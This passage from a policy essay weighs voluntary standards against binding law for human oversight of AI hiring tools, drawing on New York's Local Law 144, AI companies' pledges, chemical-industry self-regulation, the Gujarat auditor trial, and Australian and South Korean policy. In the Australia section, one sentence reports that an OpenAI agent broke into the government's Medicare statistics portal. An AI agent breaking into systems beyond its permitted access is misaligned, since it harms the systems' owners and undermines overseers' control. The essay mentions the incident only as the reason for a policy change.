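WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department now has more money and staff, a new research and analytics division, and a commissioner, Sam Levine, who used to run consumer protection at the FTC. The law firm advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. In October 2026, The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* described Levine's AI strategy as emphasising enforcing existing laws. Fines under Local Law 144 would be the clearest sign that the department is applying this strategy to hiring.

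More staff won't solve the problem of scope, because an investigator still has to establish how much weight an employer gives a ranking. The city could require every employer that uses a ranking tool to declare it, whatever the recruiters' role. A false declaration would be much easier to prove than an unfair weighting. A voluntary standard wouldn't have avoided the problem either, since it lets the employer decide whether to comply.

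### How well companies have kept their pledges

In 2023, leading AI companies made voluntary commitments to the White House on matters such as safety testing, security and labelling AI-generated content. These commitments help show whether companies keep promises that nobody can enforce, although none of them required a person to oversee an AI system's decisions.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scores the companies on what they had publicly done. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of leading developers, each scored at least 60%.

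Like the New York figures, these scores have a disclosure problem. A low score doesn't prove that a company broke its promise, because it might protect its models very well and publish nothing about it. The White House hadn't set up any way to monitor the commitments, and their wording was often too vague to establish what would count as keeping them.

The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites a study in which companies did best on measures such as watermarking AI-generated content and worst on securing model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, against theft. Part of the reason may be that outsiders can look for a watermark but can't easily inspect a company's security. If so, companies may also do poorly on pledges of human oversight, because customers can't see whether a recruiter reads a CV.

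At a summit in Seoul in 2024, twenty companies promised to publish safety frameworks. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight of them hadn't done so. This is one of the few pledges that outsiders can check with certainty, because they can see whether a company has published a framework.

Publishing a safety framework doesn't ensure that outsiders can check a company's commitments. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored 12 frameworks against 65 criteria, and the scores were low. They found many commitments too vague for anyone to tell whether a company had kept them. They acknowledge that low scores may be natural in a young field, since the criteria draw on industries with decades of experience in managing risk.

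The leading AI companies are few, famous and under constant scrutiny from journalists and researchers, while Local Law 144 applies to a large and unknown number of employers, most of which nobody is watching. The gap between the 60% for the AI companies and the 5% in New York therefore doesn't show that pledges work better than law. The White House Accord of September 2026 at least adds outside auditors and some deadlines, but no fines.

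### Chemical companies that promised to do better

Other industries have longer records with voluntary standards. After a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, American chemical companies feared strict new laws. Their trade association made a programme called Responsible Care a condition of membership. Members had to adopt codes on matters such as preventing pollution, but in the early years nobody outside the industry checked that they did, and the association didn't expel companies that fell short.

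*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared members with other chemical companies. It found that companies that polluted more for their size and sector were more likely to join, and that members improved more slowly than non-members. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) found that members' plants raised their toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% relative to comparable plants.

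The chemical industry's experience counts against the argument that the threat of regulation makes voluntary schemes effective. The industry faced a serious threat, which prompted companies to sign up but didn't get them to pollute less than their competitors. A company that only wants to calm legislators can stop making changes once it is certified.

However, Mueller and Yoo cite a study by Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), which also looked at toxic emissions in the United States and found that they fell faster in states where pollution had been high and environmental groups had more members. This suggests that companies do act when they expect strict rules. The studies are compatible if the threat of strict rules works on companies individually but a club without sanctions lets its worst members hide among the others.

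All of these researchers relied on emissions figures that federal law required plants to report. Without that law, Responsible Care might still look like a success. No similar law requires organizations to report how many AI errors their human reviewers catch. A government that prefers voluntary standards could still require such reports, so that it could at least tell whether the standards were working.

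The association began requiring outside certification in the 2000s. Whether that helps depends a lot on who chooses the certifier.

### Changing who pays the auditor

In the Indian state of Gujarat, many factories had to hire a private auditor to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. The factory chose the auditor and paid the bill. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, tested a different arrangement over two years with 473 factories. (*Null Compliance* cites the study as evidence that auditors can submit false data.)

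About half of the factories kept the old system. For the others, the researchers made several changes:

- they assigned the auditor at random;
- they paid every auditor a fixed fee from a central fund;
- other technicians repeated some of the measurements soon afterwards;
- in the second year, auditors earned more if their figures were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulate pollution, when 59% actually did. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory complied, and the factories began to pollute less, presumably because they expected the regulator to learn the truth. Because the researchers changed several things at once, they couldn't say exactly how much each contributed.

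The old system in Gujarat looks uncomfortably like certification to ISO/IEC 42001, where the vendor chooses and pays the certifier, and like Local Law 144, where the employer chooses the auditor. One difference is that accreditation bodies check certifiers. But a management system audit also involves more judgement than a pollution reading, which makes it easier for an auditor to be lenient.

A government could copy most of the trial for AI. Illinois will require annual audits of large AI developers from 2028, and the state could assign auditors at random from an approved pool and pay them from a common fund. Repeating the measurements is harder. A technician can put a probe into a chimney a week later and get a comparable reading, but rechecking the two recruiters would mean planting a new batch of wrong rankings. These rechecks would cost more, but they could be limited to a small random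 sample of employers, since auditors wouldn't know which of their reports would be checked.

### Australia's changes of plan

Australia has tried or considered most of these options in two years. In September 2024 its government published a Voluntary AI Safety Standard with ten "guardrails", including one on human control. At the same time it proposed making similar guardrails mandatory for high-risk AI. The voluntary standard was supposed to help companies prepare for mandatory rules.

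In December 2025 the government set that proposal aside. Its National AI Plan relied instead on existing laws and a new AI safety institute. After an OpenAI agent broke into its Medicare statistics portal, the government changed course again and now plans to introduce a dedicated AI law in 2027.

If Mueller and Yoo are right that the threat of regulation drives companies to adopt standards, Australia removed that incentive for most of a year. Companies that had spent money preparing for the mandatory guardrails got no legal benefit over those that had waited. The next time the government publishes a voluntary standard and promises that a law will follow, companies may reasonably wait. It's hard to say how much this mattered, because there are no good figures on how many companies followed the standard before or after the change.

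Australia's caution helped the government avoid rules that might have fitted badly with its existing laws, and it can now learn from the problems in Europe. But the government has not yet carried out its plans, and a job applicant whom an Australian employer rejects today has to rely on privacy and discrimination law.

### South Korea's law without fines

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Companies that provide "high-impact" AI must, among other things, arrange for people to manage and supervise it, explain its results as far as possible and keep records of their safety measures. Hiring is one of the areas the law covers. The government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year, so that companies could learn the rules.

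The EU and South Korea both gave companies more time. The EU postponed the duties, so a vendor that ignores Article 14 in 2026 isn't breaking the law. South Korea postponed only the fines, so a Korean company that neglects oversight is already in breach. A customer could raise that breach in a contract dispute, and officials can find out where companies are struggling before they start fining them. South Korea's approach seems the better use of a delay, provided the guidance is good enough for companies to know what to do.

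The fines are small, at most 30 million won (roughly $20,000), and don't apply directly to poor oversight. A company can be fined for failing to tell users about AI, failing to appoint a local representative when it needs one, or disobeying an order to correct a violation. A provider with no human supervision would therefore risk a fine only if it disobeyed such an order, and for a large company the order would matter far more than the fine.

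It is too early to tell whether the law has improved oversight. A fair comparison with Australia would need data on what companies in both countries actually do, but neither government has made companies report how well their overseers perform.

### Which instrument suits which kind of oversight

The choice depends mainly on how bad the harm can be, how easily an outsider can measure the oversight, how many firms are involved and what the regulator can manage.

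| Condition | Favours a voluntary standard | Favours a binding rule |
|---|---|---|
| Severity of harm | Mistakes are cheap and easy to reverse | People can lose their health, freedom or income |
| Ease of measurement | Customers can check the result themselves | Customers can't, but an inspector with access can |
| Number of firms | A few well-known firms that others watch closely | Many firms, some of which nobody has heard of |
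| Regulator capacity | No authority could yet inspect anyone | An authority has staff, or people can sue for themselves |

The **severity** of the possible harm matters most. A voluntary standard is enough for an AI tool that sorts a company's meeting notes and occasionally needs a person to correct it. If an insurer's tool decides who gets medical treatment, it is hard to justify leaving human review up to the insurer, even if the binding rule is imperfect.

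How easily oversight can be measured affects how to write a rule as much as whether to have one. When it is easy to measure, as with an emergency stop on a machine, the law can require it and a standard can specify the test. When it is hard to measure, compliance with either a standard or a detailed law tends to become paperwork. A legislature would do better to require evidence, for instance by making employers test their reviewers and report the results. It could set a minimum once it knew what good reviewers can achieve.

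A regulator's options depend on how many firms it oversees. A small team could get to know the handful of companies that build the most advanced models, and a broken pledge by one of them would probably make the news. The same team couldn't visit every employer that buys a CV tool. For a large group, the law should rely on duties that an official can check without a visit, such as registering the tool and keeping logs, with closer inspection of a sample. Regulating vendors also helps because one vendor may supply hundreds of employers, but vendor rules can't make those employers hire enough recruiters.

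**Capacity** to enforce a rule is the condition that governments most often take for granted. A law that nobody enforces may be worse than an openly voluntary standard if applicants believe that the law protects them. But capacity can grow, as it has at New York's department, and a right to sue can make up for some of what a regulator lacks. For example, the drivers who took Uber to court in Amsterdam got further than many authorities have.

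These conditions can favor different choices. For the CV tool, there are too many employers for pledges to work and the oversight is too hard to measure for a simple rule, but the harm to a rejected applicant is serious enough to need a remedy. The council would probably do best with a short law requiring every employer to declare its ranking tools, keep logs, test its reviewers once a year with errors that someone else has chosen, and give rejected applicants a human review on request. The council could leave the design of the buttons and the test to a standard. If it can afford only two inspectors, it should assign them to the employers that declare nothing.
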